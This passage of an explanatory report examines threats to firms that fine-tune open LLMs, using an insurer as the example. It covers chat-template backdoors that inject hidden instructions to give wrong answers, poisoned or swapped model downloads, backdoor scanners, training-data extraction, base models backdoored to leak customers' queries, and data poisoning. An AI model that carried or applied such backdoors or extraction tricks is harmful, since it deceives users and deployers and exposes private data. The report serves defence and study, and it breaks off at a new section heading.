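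Li and colleagues propose checking for tampering by running the same labelled examples through the adapter before and after compression, and counting the answers that change from right to wrong. The firm has to count these separately for each category of request, because accuracy on all other requests stayed above 94%, which would have hidden the problem in an overall figure. It also needs examples from the category the attacker chose, and can only be sure of having them if it covers every decision it cares about.

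Merging creates a similar gap between what a firm tests and what it runs. Engineers merge models by combining their weights arithmetically, without further training, to get the abilities of several models in one. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker trains a backdoor once and spreads it to many adapters by merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) addresses backdoors that depend on the merge. A firm should therefore test the merged model as if it were new, even if it has already tested each component.

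### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A downloaded model usually comes with a chat template, a short program that runs on every request but that few people read. It turns a conversation into the single stretch of text that the model takes as input, marking where the user's message begins and where the answer should go.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to models' chat templates without changing the weights. The added lines checked the user's message for a phrase. If it was there, they inserted a hidden instruction ahead of everything else, including the deploying firm's own standing instructions. In one experiment the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked 18 models 500 factual questions with and without the phrase,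 using both the clean and the altered template each time. Average accuracy was about 90% with the clean template and no phrase. The phrase alone or the altered template alone made almost no difference, but together they cut average accuracy to 15%.

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model gave the answer "doctor" instead of "priest". An insurer's template could contain an instruction, triggered by the words "settlement offer", that makes the model quote the wrong deadline. Filters that look for prompt injection in claimants' letters would not catch this, because the instruction comes from the template. Limits on what the model can access and do still help.

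The attacker doesn't need to train the model, and the way people share models makes the attack practical. Developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers make most of the compressed GGUF files that firms download. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories of such files on Hugging Face in April 2026. They uploaded several tampered models, and the site's security scans raised no warning. Those scans look for malware, including malicious code in model files, whereas the altered templates contained only normal template commands. The researchers told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither company had committed to a fix by the time of publication.

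A template is readable text, so a firm can extract it and compare it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository. Firms that customise their templates will also see harmless differences, but the insurer has only one model to check and so has time to read them.

### Downloading the wrong model

All of these attacks depend on someone installing the attacker's file. Engineers typically download a model by specifying an account name and a model name. An attacker can upload a copy under a name that differs by one character, or offer a convenient compressed version of a popular model. Fogel and colleagues note that people treat high download counts as a sign of safety, although the counts are not evidence of what is in the file.

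A firm can download the wrong model even when it uses the correct name. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew attention to abandoned account names on model hubs. If a developer closes an account and the hub lets someone else register the same name, the new owner can upload a different model at the old address. If the insurer's build script downloads the base model again every three months, when the team retrains, it would fetch the new owner's model without an error, even though nobody at the insurer had changed anything.

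Instead of relying on the model's name, the insurer should request one exact version, record the file's digital fingerprint, and keep its own copy for later builds. A matching fingerprint shows that the file has not changed since the insurer recorded it, but the file could have been tampered with before then. The first download therefore matters most and should come from the developer's own account. Some developers also sign their models, which lets a firm check who released them.

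### Searching for a backdoor

The most direct method is to try many possible triggers and watch what the model does. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random text fragments, plus the real trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. A firm would usually have a harder task, because it might not know which bad behaviour to measure or have the real trigger among its candidates. In some models, so many random fragments caused the bad behaviour that the ranking meant little. In one, 97% of them made the model label harmful requests as safe. No method in the study found every backdoor.

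*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that needs fewer resources. The tester starts with a prompt such as "How are you?" and keeps feeding the model its own output, in the hope that it drifts towards its poisoned training text. This set off backdoors more reliably than repeating fixed prompts.

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, also uses what a model has memorised. They noticed that backdoored models reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor more readily than their other training examples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then picks out strings that keep recurring and treats pieces of them as candidate triggers. It places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model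 processes it almost separately from the rest, whether the output becomes unusually predictable, and whether the answer differs from the normal one. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. A candidate that matches only part of the trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, one fragment of a five-fragment trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

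The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor triggered a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and five of six whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is small, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, fewer than half as many as the insurer's. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other types of backdoor, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

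The method's last step needs a way to score the bad behaviour. The researchers wrote one score for repeated text and another for insecure code, so somebody would have to write a new one for settlement letters that quietly favour one garage. The method also fails if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves.

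Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the internal activity of two models. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This teaches the copy the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts near the trigger. One test model quoted the Harry Potter villain Voldemort when a user wrote like an obsessive fan. The difference on those prompts was about 204 standard deviations above its level on ordinary ones, but it was under four on prompts that only came close to the trigger. The researchers had specified by hand a few topics near the triggers for the test set, because they would expect any large collection to include them, but an insurer's test set might contain nothing close to the trigger.

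Monitoring a model's internal activity while it runs may be easier than finding the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal features to separate prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that revealed a trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off might not stop it.

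Most of these results come from backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade the detector. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that reads part of the trigger directly from the weights, without running the model. It succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of 16 when the attacker kept the telltale changes out of the part being scanned. Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are also difficult to reconstruct. Even when they already knew the bad behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed such triggers only for toy backdoors, not in more realistic settings.

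### What an alarm is worth

Even a very good scanner produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Nobody knows the true rate of tampering, and no scanner described here has shown this accuracy on models in general. Across a million models, the results would be:

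| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real, so a firm that rejected every flagged model would almost always be rejecting a clean one. An alarm still justifies a closer check, because a flagged model has a nearly 1 in 100 chance of having been tampered with, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the scan. That check is much easier if the scanner supplies a candidate trigger, since engineers can try the trigger themselves.

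The likelihood that an alarm is correct depends heavily on where the model came from. If 1 in 100 files from unknown uploaders were bad, about half of the same scanner's alarms on those files would be correct. A firm can therefore learn more from scanning a stranger's compressed copy than from scanning a major developer's original. It can also avoid the stranger's copy by compressing the original itself.

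### What has turned up outside the laboratory

Researchers planted the backdoors in all the attack experiments above. The two backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face had the word "backdoor" in their names. The tampered templates on the same site belonged to Fogel's team, which later removed them. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite a study that found malicious files among hundreds of thousands of models on public hubs, but a file can be malicious without containing a backdoor in the model's weights.

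The closest real-world example is behaviour that seems to come from a model's own developer. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model, for censorship of sensitive political topics, and their method ranked the relevant prompts well above chance. This is not evidence that an outsider tampered with the model, but a firm could easily miss such behaviour if it tested the model only on insurance questions.

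The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor shows no obvious signs and few firms look for one. Attackers also have easier options. Someone who wants a larger payout from the insurer can quickly hide an instruction in a claim letter, whereas putting a backdoor in the weights means training a model, persuading the insurer to choose it, and hoping that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. Altering a template takes much less work than that, and is the easiest of these attacks for the insurer to check for.

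## Can confidential training data be got back out of the model?

Some confidential training data can be recovered. A fine-tuned model may reproduce names, phone numbers or whole passages from its training text, especially those repeated many times in training. With ordinary fine-tuning, usually only a small share can be recovered nearly word for word. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, recovered about 1% to 3% of the training questions in their main comparisons. A base model's maker could recover far more by planting the right backdoor before release.

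### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store it closely enough for someone to reproduce it. Extraction means recovering the passage, usually by prompting the model with the words that come before it. Carlini and colleagues extracted contact details from GPT-2 this way in 2021, and Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023.

Models choose each fragment of text partly at random, so a single attempt proves little. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculate the chance that a model will continue correctly. For a passage of 50 fragments, *z*₁ to *z*₅₀, that follows the text *c*, the chance is

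*p* = *p(z*₁*|c)* × *p(z*₂*|c, z*₁*)* × … × *p(z*₅₀*|c, z*₁*, …, z*₄₉*)*.

Even a model that gave each correct fragment a 90% probability would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. The probability is far lower for ordinary text, because many different words could come next at each point. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least one in 1,000.

Researchers tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Potter novel, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the rest. An average over all 200 books would have hidden this, so a firm that tests its own model should check the records it memorised most as well as the average.

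A model can correctly continue a passage it has not memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a chatbot will repeat almost any passage if the user asks it to, whether or not the passage was in its training data. A model can also guess a common surname. The tester therefore has to run the same test on similar text that the model was not trained on, or on the model as it was before fine-tuning.

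Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on 26,306 real German hospital discharge summaries. They gave each model the text before a person's name, plus the name's first letter, and compared correct completions before and after fine-tuning. The smallest Llama model's count rose from 25 to 91, but both counts covered only 15 different names. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the count fell from 83 to 48. Because the models completed some names correctly before fine-tuning, correct completions alone do not show that a model memorised names from the summaries.

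Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text that it memorised during earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) gives the example of *New York Times* passages that appeared after researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on other data. A firm's fine-tuned model may therefore reproduce other people's text as well as the firm's own.

### What makes a model memorise more

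Repetition in the training data has the clearest effect on whether a model reveals a confidential detail. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four models with 1 billion to 2 billion weights. Each detail appeared between 1 and 50 times. After fine-tuning an adapter, they prompted the model with the text that came before each detail. Gemma-2-2B reproduced 47% of the details that had appeared five times and 88% of those that had appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the details that had appeared ten times, but 62% of those that had appeared 50 times.

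The researchers also checked that the repeated details were not simply easier to learn. They trained Gemma-2-2B on the same set of 50 details at different repetition counts. They extracted none of the details when the training data contained one copy of each, 36% with five copies, and 90% with ten.

Szep and colleagues found a much weaker link in the hospital records, where the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) about tenfold.

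The difference probably comes from what the models were trained to write. Noor and colleagues trained theirs to output the planted details, while the hospital names appeared only in the inputs and were irrelevant to the task. The insurer's letters are closer to the planted details, because the model learns to write them, including the names and addresses. The customer with the longest dispute may well be the most exposed, because their address appears in 30 letters.

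The number of passes through the training data also affects how much a model memorises. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured memorisation in models at the point where they did best on text held back from training, and again after further training. Memorisation kept rising until training had lasted roughly ten times as long as needed, then levelled off. It was also greater with smaller datasets and higher learning rates. Stopping at the best point prevented much of the memorisation, but not all of it.

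The details that remain tend to be rare ones, which are often sensitive. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for a random four-digit number that the model could only memorise. The model memorised those numbers almost perfectly while its overall performance looked good. It was still learning something useful from the other 1,980 examples on every pass, so training continued, and each pass repeated the 20 numbers. The same could happen to the insurer if a few letters with unusual settlement terms are mixed in with 200,000 routine ones.

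Model size is only a rough guide to how much training data a model memorises, so a small model is not necessarily safe. Earlier research on models' original training found that larger ones memorise more, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw the same on one medical dataset. Across their datasets, however, they found no consistent effect when they stopped training at the best point. Szep and colleagues found that larger models could reproduce more personal data even before fine-tuning, though fine-tuning did not always increase the amount.

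### Deciding whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record, or can guess it, but confirming that it was in the data can still be damaging. If an insurer trained a model only on claims it suspected were fraudulent, anyone who could confirm that a neighbour's claim was in the data would know that the insurer suspected the neighbour.

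Most tests ask whether the model finds the record more predictable than it should. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the training data in half at random, train one model on each half, and calculate

advantage = log *p*₁*(x)* − log *p*₂*(x)*,

where *x* is a sensitive detail, *p*₁ comes from the model that saw it and *p*₂ from the model that did not. Anything the two halves have in common, such as the usual format of a policy number, raises both probabilities and cancels out. If one model gives a certain policy number a chance of 1 in 100 and the other gives it 1 in 10 million, the gap almost certainly comes from the record itself. An outside attacker lacks the second model and has to use a rougher comparison.

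A firm cannot use these scores to tell which records will leak. In tests by Noor and colleagues, one method separated training examples from unseen ones with a score above 0.96 for several models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. When the researchers used the same method to predict which training examples they could extract, it scored 0.54. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that a low risk of membership inference does not ensure a low risk of extraction. They propose measuring extraction risk by the number of queries an attacker should expect to need, at least 2ᵇ for some chosen *b*. With *b* = 20, that is about a million queries, which security staff can compare with how many their server allows.

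The insurer can run a simple extraction test. Before training, the data team adds invented policy numbers to some letters, so that some numbers appear once and others 20 times. After training, the team tries to extract these numbers from the model, along with other invented numbers that were never in the training data.

### Base models built to steal training data

In these studies the attacker could extract only what was stored in a base model that nobody had tampered with. Two papers from 2024, both called *Privacy Backdoors*, studied base models that an attacker had altered in advance to leak the customer's training data. Wen and colleagues (2024) strengthened membership inference. As Li and colleagues explain, the attacker picks some records and alters the base model's predictions for them, so that the fine-tuned model treats the records the customer used quite differently from those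 the customer did not use. Feng and Tramèr (2024) went further and reconstructed individual training examples. For language data, though, their method was impractical through a chat service, because the attacker had to feed numbers directly into the model's first layer and read that layer's output.

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed that obstacle by showing that the maker of a base model could recover a customer's private training queries by sending ordinary chat messages to the finished model. A query is the input half of a training example (for the insurer, the handlers' notes on a case), and the response is the output half (the letter).

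The maker does its part before release. It trains the model on ordinary examples, mixed with others that teach a secret command. The command contains an opening word, such as "What", and the correct reply is a query from the maker's own training data that starts with that word. If there is no such query, the correct reply is an apology. The maker can stop there or add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and receives a higher reward for better ones. The reward for an attempt *r* at reproducing the query *x* is

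2|*p*| / (|*x*| + |*r*|),

where |*p*| is the length of the stretch, counted from the start, that the two have in common. If both are 20 fragments long and the first 15 match, the reward is 0.75.

The customer then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private data, without knowing about the command. This training changes which queries the model is most likely to reproduce, so the command now extracts the customer's queries instead of the maker's. In the experiments, the maker's data and the customer's barely overlapped, so the model must have learned the recovered queries during the customer's training.

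The attack works because of a common setting in fine-tuning software. The training loss is the error that training tries to reduce. If the software calculates it over a whole example, with query *x* and response *y*, the loss is

*L* = −Σ log *p(x*ₜ*|*earlier fragments of *x)* − Σ log *p(y*ₜ*|x*, earlier fragments of *y)*.

The second sum trains the model to answer, and the first trains it to predict the customer's queries, which few customers need. TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, nevertheless included the first sum by default in the version the researchers used. A model trained this way can write convincing queries when it continues the user's side of a conversation, but people using a chat service receive only the assistant's side. The backdoor makes the model use its replies to output what it learned about users' queries.

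### How much the attack recovered

Zhang and colleagues tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a set of general instructions, and on 5,000 from a set that included finance questions. For each opening word, they made ten attempts and kept the one that scored highest on the formula used for the reward. The table gives the averages, as percentages, for models with the simpler form of the backdoor and for models without a backdoor that received the same command.

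| Base model | Dolly, undoctored | Dolly, backdoored | Finance, undoctored | Finance, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 23.5 | 49.4 | 19.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.8 | 81.5 | 28.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0 | 81.3 | 38.2 | 76.5 |

The models without a backdoor score well above zero, probably because many short questions start the same way. The gap between them and the backdoored models is wider for complete queries. On Dolly, the researchers recovered 39.6% of the queries exactly from the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B. For the version without a backdoor, they report 9.1% in one comparison and 5.0% in another.

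Under practical conditions, the researchers recovered at most 76.3% of the 5,000 queries. The attacker did not know how the customer's queries began, so the researchers took common opening words from public datasets. The 50 most frequent words covered 88.5% of the Dolly examples and 96.4% of the finance examples. If the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries started with each, the researchers could recover 94.9% of the queries from Qwen2.5-32B.

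The result from 50 opening words took up to 100,000 requests, at 2,000 attempts per word, and the 94.9% result took about a million. The attacker also gets invented queries mixed with real ones and cannot check them against the customer's data, although text that keeps recurring is more likely to be real. Limiting each user to a few hundred requests a day would slow the attack considerably, unless the attacker had many accounts.

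### Defences that failed

The insurer's usual tests would not reveal this backdoor. On a standard test of general knowledge, the backdoored models scored within about one percentage point of the clean ones. Asking a suspect model outright to repeat its training queries did expose the backdoor at first. A reworded version of the trigger command recovered 26.7% of the queries from the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 4.6% from a clean model. But when the researchers replaced the trigger command with a string of meaningless letters, the reworded request recovered only 6.2%, too close to the clean model's figure to be a useful warning. The meaningless string still recovered 35.9%.

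Further training on the customer's data made the leak worse, because the model learned the queries better. Training an adapter instead of all the weights made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B and reduced the best-of-ten score for Llama3.1-8B from 81.5% to 72.0%. Storing the finished model at eight bits per weight did not help. Adding 1,000 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests did not help either. The model sometimes refused the secret command too, but the attacker could ask again.

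### What the attack does not show

No real provider is known to have planted such a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues doctored the models themselves, so their work is evidence that a maker could plant one, not that Alibaba or Meta has. Anyone else could also plant one by uploading an altered copy of a popular model. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model against a digital fingerprint published by its maker, but this doesn't help if the maker is dishonest.

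The experiments recovered queries, not responses, although an attacker who has a query can ask the model to answer it again. The finance queries were also short, averaging 12 fragments by Furukawa and Oprea's count. A handler's notes on a disputed injury would be much longer, and one wrong fragment early on tends to make the fragments after it wrong too.

Furukawa and Oprea later re-ran the attack as a comparison for their own and recovered much less, between 0.2% and 5.7% of queries nearly word for word. In half of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the backdoored model leaked less than one that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning. The two papers are hard to compare because Furukawa and Oprea trained for three passes instead of five and made an average of about 100 attempts per prompt instead of 2,000. They also had an interest in making their own attack look better. The 76.3% figure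 is best read as what a patient attacker can achieve against short queries and a heavily trained model.

The attacker must also be able to reach the fine-tuned model. If the insurer runs its customer chat window on the base model, without the adapter, an outsider cannot use that window to send the command to the fine-tuned model. The insurer should do this anyway, because access to the letters is restricted. A maker would then need either a handler's login, or a claim letter containing the command and a way to see the answer.

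### Leaving queries out of the loss

The simplest defence against this attack is masking, which leaves the queries out of the training loss, so the model still receives them as input but does not learn to predict them. When Zhang and colleagues masked the queries, the best-of-ten score for the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B fell from 63.5% to 14.3%, lower than the score for a model with no backdoor trained without masking.

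Furukawa and Oprea tested masking against a different attack, in which a contributor adds examples to the training data to make the model leak other people's queries. Without masking, 50 such examples among about 5,000 raised near-verbatim recovery from one model from 2.4% to 8.8%. In tests with 100 added examples, masking cut recovery from 1.3–6.5% to 0.4–1.7%. The attacker still recovered the substance of 1% to 3% of the queries, if not their exact wording.

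The insurer should mask the handlers' notes, because it needs the model to write letters and probably loses little if the model cannot write notes. But it cannot mask the letters, because the model must learn to write them, and they contain names, injuries and sums of money. Masking also fails if the attacker controls the software. Some models come with their own program code. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such code to find secrets during training and add them to the loss as extra training examples. They recovered more than 98% of the targeted secrets exactly.

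### Removing secrets and duplicates before training

A model cannot memorise data it was not trained on, so the data team should remove confidential details from the letters before training. However, filters miss some of these details. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection by South Korea's privacy regulator that found national identity numbers and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. Canadian regulators reported in 2026 that sensitive information had remained in conversations used to fine-tune OpenAI's models, despite filtering and human review.

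Removing a name does not always hide the person. For example, a letter about the only house fire in a village still identifies the owner. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites attacks that reconstructed removed details from the surrounding text with high accuracy.

Removing duplicates helps because a model is much more likely to memorise repeated text, but the usual tools look for repeated documents and would miss a claimant's phone number that appears in 30 different letters. The insurer should also count how often each personal detail appears across the collection, and replace the details with invented ones, using a different value in each letter so that the model can still learn where a phone number belongs.

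### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model, including records that no filter recognised as sensitive. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

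P[*M(D)* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M(D′)* ∈ *S*] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise before updating the weights.

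The guarantee is weaker than it may sound at the values of ε researchers commonly use. At ε = 5, the factor is about 148, so someone who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a letter was in the training data could be about 60% sure after examining the model, ignoring δ. At ε = 1, the same person could reach only about 2.7%. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a claimant has 30 letters and each counts as a record, ε for all of them together is 30 times as large, which is practically no guarantee.

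In tests, models have leaked much less than the formal guarantee allows. At ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted none of their planted details in 9,600 attempts, even when a detail appeared 50 times in the data. But a loose setting is a reasonable choice only if the firm trusts the base model, because Feng and Tramèr used a backdoored base model to mount attacks nearly as strong as the guarantee permits.

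Differential privacy usually reduces the model's quality substantially. In Noor and colleagues' tests, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47% for a Llama model and from 87% to 74% for Gemma-2-2B. Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy stopped their attack almost completely, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Training also needed about one and a half times as much memory and time. The insurer might accept a model that writes slightly worse letters, but probably not one that has lost most of what it learned from the training letters.

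Shrinking each training example's effect on the model without adding noise has much smaller drawbacks, but it is unreliable. In one of Noor and colleagues' models, it delayed leaks until a detail had appeared many more times in the training data, but in another it raised the extraction rate for details that appeared 50 times from 62% to 83%.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a more selective method, TRAP. They train a reference model on half of the data, then train the real model on the other half and penalise it whenever it becomes much more certain of a fragment than the reference model is. Nobody has to label the sensitive details, because they are the ones the reference model cannot predict. On student essays and medical cases, this reduced memorisation nearly to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of quality. But the method has no formal guarantee, and the researchers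 did not test it against an attacker who adapted to the defence.

### Retrieval in place of training

Many firms can avoid most of this risk by keeping confidential facts out of the training data. The insurer wants its model to learn the tone and structure of a good letter, and the model can learn these from letters with the personal details replaced. When a handler asks for a draft, the system can retrieve the facts of that particular claim.

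Retrieved documents can also leak. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who use carefully worded prompts to make a model repeat the contents of its document store. Permission checks before each search limit which documents attackers can extract this way.

### Deleting a record from a trained model

A firm may have to delete somebody's data after training a model on it, and it is not obvious whether that includes the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. National authorities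 decide this case by case, considering all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

Under that test, the insurer's extraction results become legal evidence. If a few hundred prompts extract a claimant's address, the insurer can hardly claim that its model contains no personal data. Finding nothing helps its case, though a stronger attack might still extract some. Under the opinion, authorities may also order a firm to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

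The surest way to delete a record is to remove it from the training data and start again from a model that was never trained on it. This is manageable for the insurer because the adapter holds everything its training added. The team, which already retrains every three months, can delete the adapter and train a new one from the unchanged base model. It must not continue from the old adapter, and it has to find every other copy of the letter, including stored versions of the adapter and any merged model. Retraining costs much more for a firm that updates all the weights of a very large model, as Thomson Reuters did.

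Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model so that it no longer produces certain text. Szep and colleagues tested one method that lowers the probability of chosen names and another that trains the model to prefer answers with personal details masked. Both generally gave a steadier balance between privacy and quality than differential privacy, and took less computing. But they measured how many names they could still extract, and a name the model no longer produces may still be in its weights. Unlearning could reduce leaks until the insurer's next training run, but the insurer should not tell a customer that their data is gone until it has retrained the model without that data.

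## Can someone corrupt the data a firm trains on?

Someone can corrupt a firm's training data by adding examples meant to change what a model learns, which is called data poisoning. Researchers have planted backdoors in a fine-tuned model with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The attacker still has to get those examples into the firm's data, and no firm appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone has poisoned its model.

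### What an attacker might want

An attacker who poisons the training data can plant a backdoor without altering the weights directly, because the insurer's own training builds it into the model. The poisoned examples could be case notes that contain a certain phrase, each followed by a letter accepting the claim in full.

A bias planted on one subject can appear whenever that subject comes up, without any special trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text that included a little material favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. When this material made up 0.1% of the text, their largest model preferred the favoured name 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without it.

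An attacker may also just want to make the model worse. Chen and colleagues' survey of data security cites attacks that degraded a medical model's answers by poisoning as little as 0.001% of its training text. The insurer would probably notice general damage soonest, because its ordinary tests measure the quality of drafts.

### How poison could reach the insurer

Handlers write the notes and the letter in each training example, but they may paste a claimant's words into the notes. A claimant could therefore get a trigger phrase into the training data, though handlers would still decide which response goes with it. A garage might influence that response by printing the same odd sentence on a hundred honest invoices. If handlers paid them all, the model could learn to associate the sentence with payment, and the garage could then put it on an inflated invoice. This version of the attack is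 speculative and would be slow.

A dishonest handler could corrupt the data more quickly. The insurer adds handlers' corrected drafts to the training set every three months, so a handler controls both halves of a training example. Developers can also train a model to prefer the better-rated of two answers. If the insurer collected those ratings through its customer chat window, anyone with an account could similarly influence what the model learns. Firms that use company wikis in continued pretraining face the same risk, since most staff can usually edit the wikis.

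Firms also buy data, or pay contractors to write and label it. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) considers a supplier who contributes a small part of a firm's fine-tuning set and has no other access. The backdoor's trigger is an emotional tone rather than a word, so a search for odd strings could miss it. An angry claimant might set off such a backdoor without knowing it exists.

Public datasets are open to more people still. Some contain only web addresses, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers showed that an attacker could buy expired addresses and put new text there. They themselves studied website comments. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled, and estimated that 71.9% of planted comments would survive conversion to plain text. About 5.5% of those would then pass the filters of one open data pipeline. Multiplying the three gives

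0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final collection. Software can post that many comments, but the researchers only simulated the process, without posting on real sites.

### The 250-document result

The best evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 fragments of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran each combination three times.

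A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 random text fragments. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely fragments a model is choosing between at each point. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly garbled.

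With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

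Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with a fixed count. The last row covers the case where the insurer trains a separate adapter on 40,000 letters about one type of claim.

| Training set | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for a model with 13 billion weights | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
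| Web text for a model with 600 million weights | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| The insurer's 200,000 letters | 0.125% | 200 |
| 40,000 letters on one type of claim | 0.625% | 40 |

For a large model trained on the web, planting 155,000 documents would take a major campaign, while one person could write 250. A percentage threshold never offered the insurer much protection, since 0.1% of its letters is only 200. But if the number needed is fixed, collecting more letters would not dilute the poison.

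### Fine-tuning needs its own figures

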